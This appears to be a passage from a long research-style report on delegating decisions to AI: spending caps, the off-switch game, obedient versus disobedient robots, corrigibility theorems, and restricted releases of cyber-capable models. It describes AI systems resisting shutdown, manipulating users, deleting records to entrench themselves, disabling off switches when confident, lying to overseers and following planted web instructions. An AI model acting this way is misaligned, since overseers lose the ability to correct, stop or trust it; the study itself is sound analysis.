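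Restricting the options can also be useless. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models an expert who decides how much to investigate before acting. Banning the option that looks best at the outset would make the expert investigate more, but that option is also the most likely to be right. In this model, leaving every option open is always at least as good as any restriction.

When an AI makes several decisions, a person can limit them jointly. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, studies an agent that makes two independent decisions with the same bias, b, in each. If b is 0.5 or more, a person who limits each decision separately does best to give the agent no discretion over either. But the person can still benefit from fixing the total of the two decisions and letting the agent divide it.

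Suppose the homeowner's AI has two repairs to fund and must spend exactly 1 in total. It is biased toward overspending by b on each, but with a fixed total the two biases cancel when it divides the money, so it spends the right amount more on the worse damage. The only error comes from the total, which may be too high or too low for the damage that occurred. The average loss per repair is 1/24, or 0.0417, whatever b is. With n repairs and a total budget of n/2, it is 1/(12n), so with ten repairs it is 0.0083. That is slightly less than the loss under the best separate caps when b is only 0.1.

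This works because the AI has the same bias on every repair. If it were biased toward spending 0.3 too much on the roof but had no bias about the pipes, it would take money from the pipes, and the average loss per repair would be 0.0642. Capping roof spending at 0.7 and leaving the pipes to the AI would give an average loss of only 0.0270.

A fixed budget also fails when one storm damages everything. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) find that someone who wants protection against every possible pattern of circumstances gains nothing from linking decisions, at least when the decisions are similar in structure. They contrast this with earlier work by Alexander Frankel, in which the person knows how often each circumstance arises but not what the agent wants, and the best protection comes from rules that link decisions, such as budgets, rankings and quotas.

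### Not knowing which cases will arise

The best cap depends on how often each amount is right, which the homeowner may not know. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, use the same model but judge each rule by its average loss in the worst case. They find that for b up to 0.5, no fixed rule does better than full discretion, which loses b². Above 0.5, the best fixed rule is to spend 0.5 every time.

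With a cap of 1 − b, the homeowner also never loses more than b². The AI overspends by b when the cap does not affect it, and otherwise the error is at most b in either direction. So by this standard the cap adds no risk, and the homeowner gains if the amounts really are evenly spread.

Randomising the rule can improve the guarantee. Suppose b is 0.5, so the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. The homeowner instead picks the rule at random before each repair. With probability 1/3 the AI must spend exactly 0.25, and with probability 2/3 it may spend any amount from 0.5 to 1. The first rule works well for small repairs and the second for large ones, so the worst-case average loss falls to 0.1875.

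The best random rule that He and colleagues find always permits one low default amount. It may also permit a higher range, whose limits vary at random, but never an amount just above the default. Because of this gap, the AI leaves the default only when the damage is serious enough to justify a large increase. The rule is still the best if the person knows only an upper limit on the AI's bias. It reduces the worst-case loss from 0.0900 to 0.0815 when b is 0.3, but makes almost no difference when b is 0.1, so a simple cap is almost as good for a nearly aligned AI.

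### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The homeowner's AI assesses damage perfectly, but real systems do not. Suppose its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, and it acts on them directly. These errors add 0.0625 to the loss. An unbiased AI with errors of this size does worse than an AI that assesses damage perfectly but has a bias of 0.2, whose loss is 0.0400.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, develop this trade-off into a general account of when to delegate. They consider a person who is uncertain about an agent's accuracy, alignment and reach (the problems and options open to the agent but not to the person).

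Trusting an AI with every possible decision is extremely demanding. Even if the AI has exactly the same values as the person, the person must defer completely to its expectations. If their values may differ, the person must be willing to accept the AI's preferences after learning what it believes and wants. This means that whenever the person would then prefer one option to another, the AI must prefer it too. If they disagreed about any pair of options, the person would do better to make that choice alone.

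The homeowner's AI fails this test even when b is 0.1. Given a choice between spending the right amount and spending 0.1 more, it always spends more. Yet using it for repairs reduces the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0100. So an AI can be worth using for a particular job even if it doesn't deserve trust in everything.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate reach with boxes that contain random prizes, some negative. The person and the AI each receive a box at random from those they can reach, and can open it or leave it. They have the same beliefs and values, and open a box if its average prize is at least zero.

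| Box | Possible prizes | Average prize | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | AI only |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | AI only |

The person gets 0.67 on average by acting alone and 1.90 by delegating to the AI. The AI also does better on the paper's score, which counts missed prizes as losses too. Lower is better on this score, and the AI gets −1.57 while the person gets −0.11. Both make the same decision about any given box, so the AI's whole advantage comes from the two extra boxes.

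Greater reach can make up for some misalignment. If the AI kept 1 for itself each time, the person would still get 0.90. But if a restriction took away the two extra boxes, the person would lose 0.33 on average by using this AI, and would do better alone.

Reach can also make an AI more harmful. Suppose the AI takes no fee, but the fifth box always loses 5 and the AI opens it anyway to earn a commission. The person's average falls to −0.10. Forbidding the AI to open that box raises the average to 0.90, while confining it to the first three boxes, which the person could have opened alone, raises the average only to 0.67.

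These calculations require an estimate of what the AI will do with each option. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning this by trial and error when the stakes are low, but acknowledge that the method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. They also assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which neither people nor current AI systems do reliably.

### When alignment is unknown

In the cases so far, the person knows roughly what the AI wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that AI agents may act for many people, or for other agents, whose objectives are unknown. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI wants either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and nobody can tell which.

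In their model, a hospital decides which patients should have a risky treatment. It gains 1 for treating someone who needs it, loses 1 for treating someone who doesn't, and gets 0 for anyone it leaves untreated. It knows what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. The hospital then takes these steps:

1. It chooses an extra attribute to show the AI, such as a pattern of irregular heartbeats. It knows how many patients have the attribute but not what this implies about their need for treatment.
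2. The AI reports how the attribute relates to need. A helpful AI reports the truth. A hostile one may lie, but its report has to agree with the share of patients known to need treatment, or the hospital would detect the lie.
3. The hospital treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need it.

Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the hospital shows the AI an attribute that 10 per cent of patients have. Treating those patients gains the hospital 0.1 per patient in the population if they all need treatment, and loses it 0.1 if none do. The AI cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 90 per cent, because at least half of them, or 45 per cent of all patients, would have to need treatment.

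The hospital therefore controls the possible harm by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. Every increase in that number, up to 30 per cent of patients, adds as much to the worst loss as to the best gain. The hospital should show the AI an attribute that 30 per cent of patients have if it thinks the AI is more likely to be helpful than hostile, and nothing if it thinks the opposite. The threshold is a one-half probability that the AI is helpful, which is the value of the break-even formula L / (L + G) when L and G are equal. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the same threshold applies whenever the share needing treatment is below one third or above two thirds in every group the hospital can already distinguish.

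A more even split gives a hostile AI more room to lie. Suppose 40 per cent of a hospital's patients need treatment, and the hospital shows the AI an attribute that exactly those patients have. The AI can report that no patients with the attribute need treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This agrees with the known total, since two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. The hospital then treats the 60 per cent who don't need it.

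An attribute shared by just under 20 per cent avoids this problem. At 20 per cent or more, the AI could claim that half of the remaining patients need treatment. The hospital's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Attribute shared by 40% | Attribute shared by just under 20% | No attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

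The hospital should show the AI the wider attribute if the chance that the AI is hostile is below one third, the narrower attribute if the chance is between one third and one half, and nothing if it is higher. When there are several groups of patients, the hospital should first limit the AI in the groups where the share needing treatment is furthest from half. For example, as its distrust grows, it should limit the AI in a group where 65 per cent need treatment before one where 52 per cent do.

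The hospital can do even better if it knows limits on what an attribute could reveal. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital is unsure about the AI, the best attributes can prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. If 30 per cent need treatment and the chance of hostility is one half, the formula implies that the hospital should show the AI an attribute that about 16 per cent of patients have. At best, all of those patients need treatment. At worst, 16 per cent of them still do, so the lie does less harm. The expected payoff is about 0.03 per patient, compared with zero in the simpler model, and showing the AI something remains worthwhile until the chance of hostility reaches about 71 per cent.

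Real cases should usually fall between these extremes. The best case requires both a helpful AI and an attribute that is as useful as possible, and few misaligned systems would choose the most damaging lie available. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions for later work. Still, their approach caps the damage without requiring a judgement about the AI's motives. The homeowner could use it too, by giving a new agent one repair in ten.

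### What built-in limits cost users

Users choose some limits on an AI, but the company that trained the model has already chosen others, usually the same ones for every customer. A limit that suits one customer may be wrong for another. For example, if a vendor imposed a cap of 0.7 because some of its agents had a bias of 0.3, a homeowner whose agent had a bias of 0.1 would lose 0.0153, more than they would lose with no cap.

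Park studies limits of this kind in the advice that language models give to organisations. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a model can produce given how its vendor has trained it. Let p₀ be the model's usual distribution of recommendations in some situation, and let κ be how far the training allows it to move from there:

feasible set = all distributions p for which KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

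KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model normally picks one of two options 90 per cent of the time, making them equally likely requires a κ of at least 0.51. If it normally picks one 99 per cent of the time, κ must be at least 1.61. A user can change the prompt but cannot increase κ.

To test how tight these limits are, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that matched the values vendors say they train for, such as safety and honesty, and one that served the organisation's commercial interests. In one dilemma, tests of a food product show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the problem or stop until it finds the source. Each model answered 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three kinds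 of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A reversal means that a model favoured the vendor's option with a neutral prompt but the commercial one under pressure. The table covers only dilemmas in which the model favoured the vendor's option at first.

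| | Llama before | Llama after | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose vendor's option, neutral prompt | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose vendor's option, under pressure | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |
| Reversals | 20 of 30 | 5 of 57 | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The training made Llama's recommendations much harder to reverse, but the reversal rates exaggerate how differently the models responded to pressure. The raw Llama model started close to an even split, so a small change could reverse its recommendation. On average, pressure moved it by 15 percentage points and the trained version by 10. GPT moved by 26 points, more than either, but it started from 100 per cent, so its advice seldom changed sides.

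A raw model's even split also may not reflect any weighing of the options, since such models often follow instructions poorly. The split is therefore a doubtful standard for how flexible a good adviser should be. Because κ is not observable, the experiment shows only that reversals were rare under three short prompts and does not rule out that other prompts could produce them.

In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked the interests of five groups in eight business decisions, 50 times each. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The weights given to the groups were about as unequal overall as before, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another. An organisation that treated such a model's rankings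 as neutral would adopt priorities it had not chosen.

Whether this rigidity leaves people worse off depends on whose freedom is at stake. A food company that cannot get a model to recommend continuing production loses some help with a plan it may be legally entitled to follow, but its customers may be safer. Park also describes a case where the loss is harder to justify. The law requires a firm to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but a model trained to avoid discrimination will not endorse the result.

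In either case, the organisation can ignore the advice, so it loses the AI's help but still makes the decision. It may also be able to switch vendors. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed its recommendation in seven of nine cases and Claude in one. But neither model reversed its recommendation in any of the 24 cases about physical safety and honesty, so on those issues an organisation would have faced the same limit with either model.

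## Human override and the cost of obedience

A spending cap, or a refusal that a vendor has trained into a model, applies regardless of what people later learn or want. An override instead leaves the AI with all its abilities but makes how it uses them depend on what people say.

If an AI agent buys a chemical that hospitals also need, capping its purchases at 7 tonnes protects the hospitals, but it also limits the agent in a year when they need none. Without the cap, a manager who can cancel orders could let the agent buy 9 tonnes that year. But the cap works even when the manager is asleep or doesn't care about hospitals.

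### The off-switch game

An override is useful only if the AI leaves it in place. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would have a reason to do so. In their model, the AI wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, and it has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
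3. It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action or switches the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never makes a mistake allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of deferring is

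0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

| Chance of human error | Switch off | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Deferring beats acting when e is below 0.4. It also beats banning the action when e is below 0.6, since a ban, like switching off, is worth 0.

The threshold of 0.4 is the AI's own chance of being wrong. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 10p − 10e. So deferring is better when e < 1 − p. An AI that is 95 per cent sure defers only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time, and an AI that is certain never gains by deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, under several models of human error, that an AI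 overseen by a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The person's answer matters because it carries information about whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to strike the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting to see if it struck could never be better than choosing the best option immediately. In the table, a person with an error rate of 0.5 is no more informative than lightning, and deferring to them yields half as much as acting.

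For the case where the AI's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of a correction

Responsiveness is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that goes against what the AI would have done on its own. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty, and the second term grows with its confidence that one choice is better.

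People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the model, a person who errs 12 per cent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10 errs 45 per cent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. An AI that is 60 per cent sure would then defer on the important action and go ahead with the trivial one, which is roughly how a good assistant behaves. The paper's example of someone who should not have an override is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has very poor judgement, so offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

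A designer could encourage deference by making an AI less confident than its evidence warrants, but the AI would then sometimes defer when acting would be better. Suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, the evidence supports 95 per cent confidence that the action is good, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth 9 on average and deferring 8.5. An AI built to be only 80 per cent confident would defer, losing 0.5 on average. If the evidence was misleading and 80 per cent was the right figure, deferring would gain 1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from such caution grows with the number of actions the AI has to choose between.

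The probabilities in the example can also represent shares of the goals people might have. If the action helps with 60 per cent of those goals and harms the rest, the averages are a simple measure of human POWER. When e is 0.5, acting at once gives a higher average than deferring, 2 against 1. But for the goals the action harms, acting at once gives −10 and deferring gives −5. Someone who cares about the worst-served goals might therefore want the AI to defer even to a fairly unreliable person.

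The result assumes that the AI has no goal except the person's good, so the argument does not show that an AI with other aims has reason to accept a veto. It also assumes that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself.

### When disobedience serves people better

In the off-switch game, people can only say yes or no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a specific order every round and can ignore it. Each of ten possible actions has ten features, and the robot doesn't know how much weight the person gives each feature. The features change every round, but the weights stay the same. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes random mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer.

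An obedient robot carries out every order, including mistaken ones. Another kind of robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much weight the person gives to different considerations, then picks the action that seems best. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, provided its model of the person is right. The two robots do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes.

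In their simulations, such a robot disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained more from disobeying people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to reach that gain because their orders revealed less about what they wanted.

These results depend on the robot accounting for every feature that matters to the person. Suppose a traveller asks an AI to book one of three trains. The first costs £20 and takes four hours, the second costs £32 and takes three, and the third costs £40 and takes two. If she cares only about price and time, the second train can't be the best. It beats the first only if an hour is worth more than £12 to her, and it beats the third only if an hour is worth less than £8. An AI that considers only price and time will treat an order for the second train as a mistake, even if she chose it because it is the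 only one with a wheelchair space.

Milli and colleagues left some features out of a robot's model of what people care about. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

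They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with the right features should nearly always have chosen the ordered action. If it often disagrees, it has probably missed something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were.

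All the evidence comes from simulated people who make random mistakes. Real people make systematic mistakes. They also change their minds, and a robot that assumes their preferences are fixed would at first treat the change as a mistake.

### Refusals that people can overrule

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that disobeys should give its reasons. They also argue that people should be able to overrule some refusals if they have the authority and accept liability for the result.

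| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would waste the machine's time | In an emergency |

A robot taxi could therefore refuse to make an illegal U-turn, but a passenger who needed to reach a hospital could make it turn anyway. This is better than the silent disobedience of the robot in the simulations because the person can answer the AI's objection, as the traveller could by mentioning her wheelchair.

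The categories are hard to apply, however. Slavkovik and colleagues treat a refusal to send phishing emails as an ethical objection, which the user could overrule according to the table, even though the emails would harm other people. They are also inconsistent about a robot guide dog that refuses to cross the road because a driver is running a red light. They first class this refusal as one that nobody should be able to overrule, then argue that people should be able to accept risks to themselves. This is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often machines would wrongly refuse or users would wrongly overrule them.

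### What a reliable off switch guarantees

An off switch can fail people even if it works. A chatbot that wants a longer conversation might persuade the user not to press it, or might shut down and continue in another window. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability, which rules out such failures with three conditions:

1. Obedience: the AI always shuts down when the person asks, and so do any other agents it has created.
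2. Vigilance: the person always asks for a shutdown when, given what they know, they should expect the AI's carrying on to be worse for them. The AI has to behave in a way that ensures this, which rules out deceiving the person about its plans.
3. Caution: shutting the AI down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level chosen in advance.

The third condition is needed because an AI can do harm even when it obeys a vigilant manager. Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's medicine deliveries and deletes the records that staff would need to do the job themselves. Letting it continue is worth −5 and shutting it down is worth −20. A vigilant manager leaves it running, and the AI never disobeys, but the hospital is worse off than the neutral level.

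If all three conditions hold, the AI's expected effect on the person cannot be negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks for a shutdown and gets one, so

expected utility with the AI ≥ expected utility if it shuts down ≥ 0

Obedience and vigilance also protect people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that the two together are equivalent to a version of Turner's non-obstruction test. When both hold, having the AI is at least as good as shutting it down, whatever the person comes to want, provided that the change in what they want does not make them less vigilant.

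An AI that merely shuts down at the right times offers the user less protection. In one example, a chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel, so the conversation ends exactly when it should. But if the user comes to care about being obeyed for its own sake, their utility falls to −1, while shutting the chatbot down would give 0.

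The guarantee covers only averages, so serious harm can still occur in individual cases. The AI might also manipulate people about something other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A person who knows little about the AI may be able to stay vigilant only by shutting it down almost every time, which is safe but gives up most of its help.

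Vigilance is also hard to build in. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that ensures all three conditions, but it requires the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it instead.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid this requirement by giving the AI five objectives in strict order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. "Corrigible" here means open to correction and shutdown. The objectives are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the off-switch example with an error rate of 0.5, this AI would wait for permission even though acting at once is worth 1 more on average, a loss that the disobedient robot was designed to avoid.

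Nayebi also bounds the chance that an AI with imperfectly learned objectives will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. For a single decision, that chance is at most the AI's combined error times the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, which the designer sets through the weights. With an error of 0.05 and margins of 10, 5 and 1, the bound is 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 1) = 0.065.

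A second theorem covers repeated decisions, but its conditions can all hold only if the discount rate γ is below 0.1. The AI would have to give each round less than a tenth of the weight it gives the one before, which excludes any system that plans far ahead.

Deference does not ensure a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible and harmful, or beneficial and not corrigible, and the off-switch table contains an example of each. When people err 70 per cent of the time, they lose 1 on average with the AI that defers and gain 2 with the one that acts without asking. Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to guarantee that people benefit.

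Nayebi shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever stop being corrigible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an inspector could certify an unfamiliar AI for a fixed period but would have to inspect it again afterwards.

### Measuring influence in bits

Obedience means that what people say shapes what the AI does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of influence in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its later actions, in bits, while its empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. They use a form of mutual information that counts influence in one direction only, so information that an agent has just passed back doesn't count.

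"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" first shows that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's whole environment, the influence of Alice's moves on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

The second result is an upper bound. For any stretch of interaction,

plasticity + empowerment ≤ the smaller of ( number of actions × log₂ of the possible actions ) and ( number of observations × log₂ of the possible observations )

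Suppose a person and an AI are planning an evening and must choose one of two films and one of two restaurants. Each makes two moves, and each move is a choice between two equally likely options. Each side's moves can carry at most 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 bits, so the bound is 2 bits.

| What happens | AI's plasticity | AI's empowerment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses both, AI books both | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
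| AI names a restaurant, person names a film, each books the other's choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| AI chooses both, person books both | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each ignores the other | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, the AI's plasticity can rise only if its empowerment falls, and vice versa. The last row shows that this trade-off holds only at the limit. If the AI and the human start paying attention to each other, the AI's plasticity and empowerment can both rise. The limit applies to one stretch of interaction at a time, and Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent could alternate between being influenced and exerting influence.

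Weakening an AI's influence on the world does not necessarily give people more influence, because the AI's environment includes more than its human user. An AI assistant also reads emails, web pages and messages from other software. If it follows instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, its plasticity is high, but the stranger is the one influencing it.

Bits of influence also don't measure whether anyone achieves a goal. An AI that always does the opposite of a yes-or-no command has the same plasticity as one that always obeys, because in both cases the command determines what the AI does. Like empowerment, plasticity doesn't register perfect service to someone whose requests never vary. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment where nothing could have turned out differently.

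### A benevolent AI that nobody can correct

These results suggest how a well-meaning AI might come to resist correction. In the off-switch game, an AI has a reason to disable the switch if it is confident that it knows what people want and has noticed that they make mistakes. Its confidence may even be justified at the time.

Suppose a town could want any of four things from its land. On their own, the residents could achieve any of them to a value of 6. One AI provides what they want now to a value of 10 but can't be redirected. Another provides whichever of the four they ask for, but only to a value of 9 because it sometimes misunderstands. All the figures are invented.

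| | What residents want now | Each of the three alternatives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI that nobody can correct | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| AI that people can redirect | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The uncorrectable AI gives the residents the best result on the first day, but they can no longer get anything else. With equal weight on the four goals, human POWER has fallen from 6 to 2.5. The residents might be delighted with the first day's result, and a survey would not detect the loss.

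The loss appears as people's goals change. Suppose the residents' goal has a 5 per cent chance of changing each year and never changes back. The uncorrectable AI is then worth 10 × 0.95ⁿ on average after n years. In the third year its value drops below that of the AI they can redirect, and in the tenth year it becomes worse than having no AI. For a goal that people are almost certain to keep, such as clean drinking water, they would lose much less by being unable to correct the AI.

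A defender of such an AI might reply that a truly benevolent one would notice when people's wishes changed and adjust. That would give people back some influence over what the AI does, but only through whatever the AI chose to observe, and they could not repair a mistake in how it interpreted them. The traveller could order the second train every week for years, and an AI that had no concept of wheelchairs would keep booking one she couldn't board.

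## AI as protection against other threats

The town in the last example could always do without an AI, which was worth 6 whatever the residents wanted. That option would be worth less if criminals were breaking into the water company's computers, a disease were spreading, or another developer's AI were interfering with what the residents were trying to do. Anyone proposing to limit the town's own AI would then have to ask how well the town could protect itself without it.

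### A contest between defence and attack

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a threat changes the baseline:

chance of staying safe = defence / (defence + attack)

If people who stay safe keep all their options and everyone else loses all of them, human POWER is proportional to the chance of staying safe.

| Situation | Defence | Attack | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on either side | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
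| AI triples only the defence | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| AI triples both | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| A limit binds only defenders, and attackers double their strength | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

The defenders in the last row are as strong as those in the first, but they are less safe because the attackers have improved.

The defending AI might also turn harmful. If this happens with probability p and people then lose everything, an AI that triples only the defence gives them a chance of (1 − p) × 0.75. This is better than having no AI on either side only if p is below one third.

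People can accept more risk from their own AI when attackers are stronger. If attackers have already tripled their strength, people have a chance of 0.25 without an AI and (1 − p) × 0.50 with one, so using it is worthwhile if p is below 0.50. A developer could use this argument to justify releasing a risky system because a rival will release one anyway. But the argument works only if the attackers would have grown stronger regardless. If they tripled their strength by copying the defenders' AI, the release should be compared with having no AI on either side, which gives a chance of 0.50, so any risk at all makes the release a mistake.

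The effect of a limit also depends on the type of threat. A virus cannot use AI, so limiting an AI that designs vaccines lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.50 and has no benefit, unless somebody might use the same AI to make a virus more dangerous. If the threat is another developer's AI, the same rule may apply to it, in which case the limit weakens both sides. In cyber security, some attackers use the same commercial models as defenders, while others use models that no rule covers.

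The formula weighs each side in proportion to its strength, but a modest advantage may be more decisive than that. If the formula used the squares of the strengths instead, tripling the defence would give 0.90 and the limit that binds only defenders would give 0.20.

### Who received the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, instead of releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that similar abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely.

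The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

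OpenAI sorts users into tiers. According to CyberScoop, in May it offered GPT-5.5 for general work, another version for security professionals doing defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under controlled conditions. In August it added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI designed it to refuse fewer requests that could serve either attack or defence.

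GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got access to those abilities first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI wanted to guard against malicious users and against the model acting without authorisation, as several AI agents did in 2026.

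### What defenders gained

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so the count of 10,000 is a poor measure of how much safer people became. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that the developers published fixes for all four. In a review that used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them.

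CERT Polska, a Polish team that responds to cyber attacks, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. The team later confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. This is better evidence of protection than OpenAI's figure for NATO's usage of up to 300 billion tokens a month, which shows only that NATO used the models heavily. All these examples come from OpenAI, which supplies the models and has no reason to publicise failures.

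In October 2026, defenders announced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a website without a password. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but couldn't work out how it could be exploited or fixed. Researchers began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and found a way to exploit it on 11 August. The fixes took until 21 October because they required major changes to the language's core.

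Tom's Hardware also raises the possibility that the flaws would have stayed harmless without AI. If so, AI would have strengthened both the attack and the defence in the contest model. But MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that Wiz, a security company, discovered both flaws independently, which suggests that an attacker could have found them too.

The announcement itself had drawbacks. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies took websites offline. Sample exploits soon circulated. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw hacking attempts rise into the millions, though it is unclear whether the attackers used AI. Sites that upgraded became safer, but those on PHP 8.1 or older received no official fix, so the discovery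 probably left them more exposed, much as someone else's AI assistant can leave a bystander worse off.

### How long a lead lasts

Restricting a model to defenders gives them an advantage only until attackers can get a similar one. One likely source is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Developers can't monitor or withdraw private copies, and users can often undo the training that makes these models refuse harmful requests.

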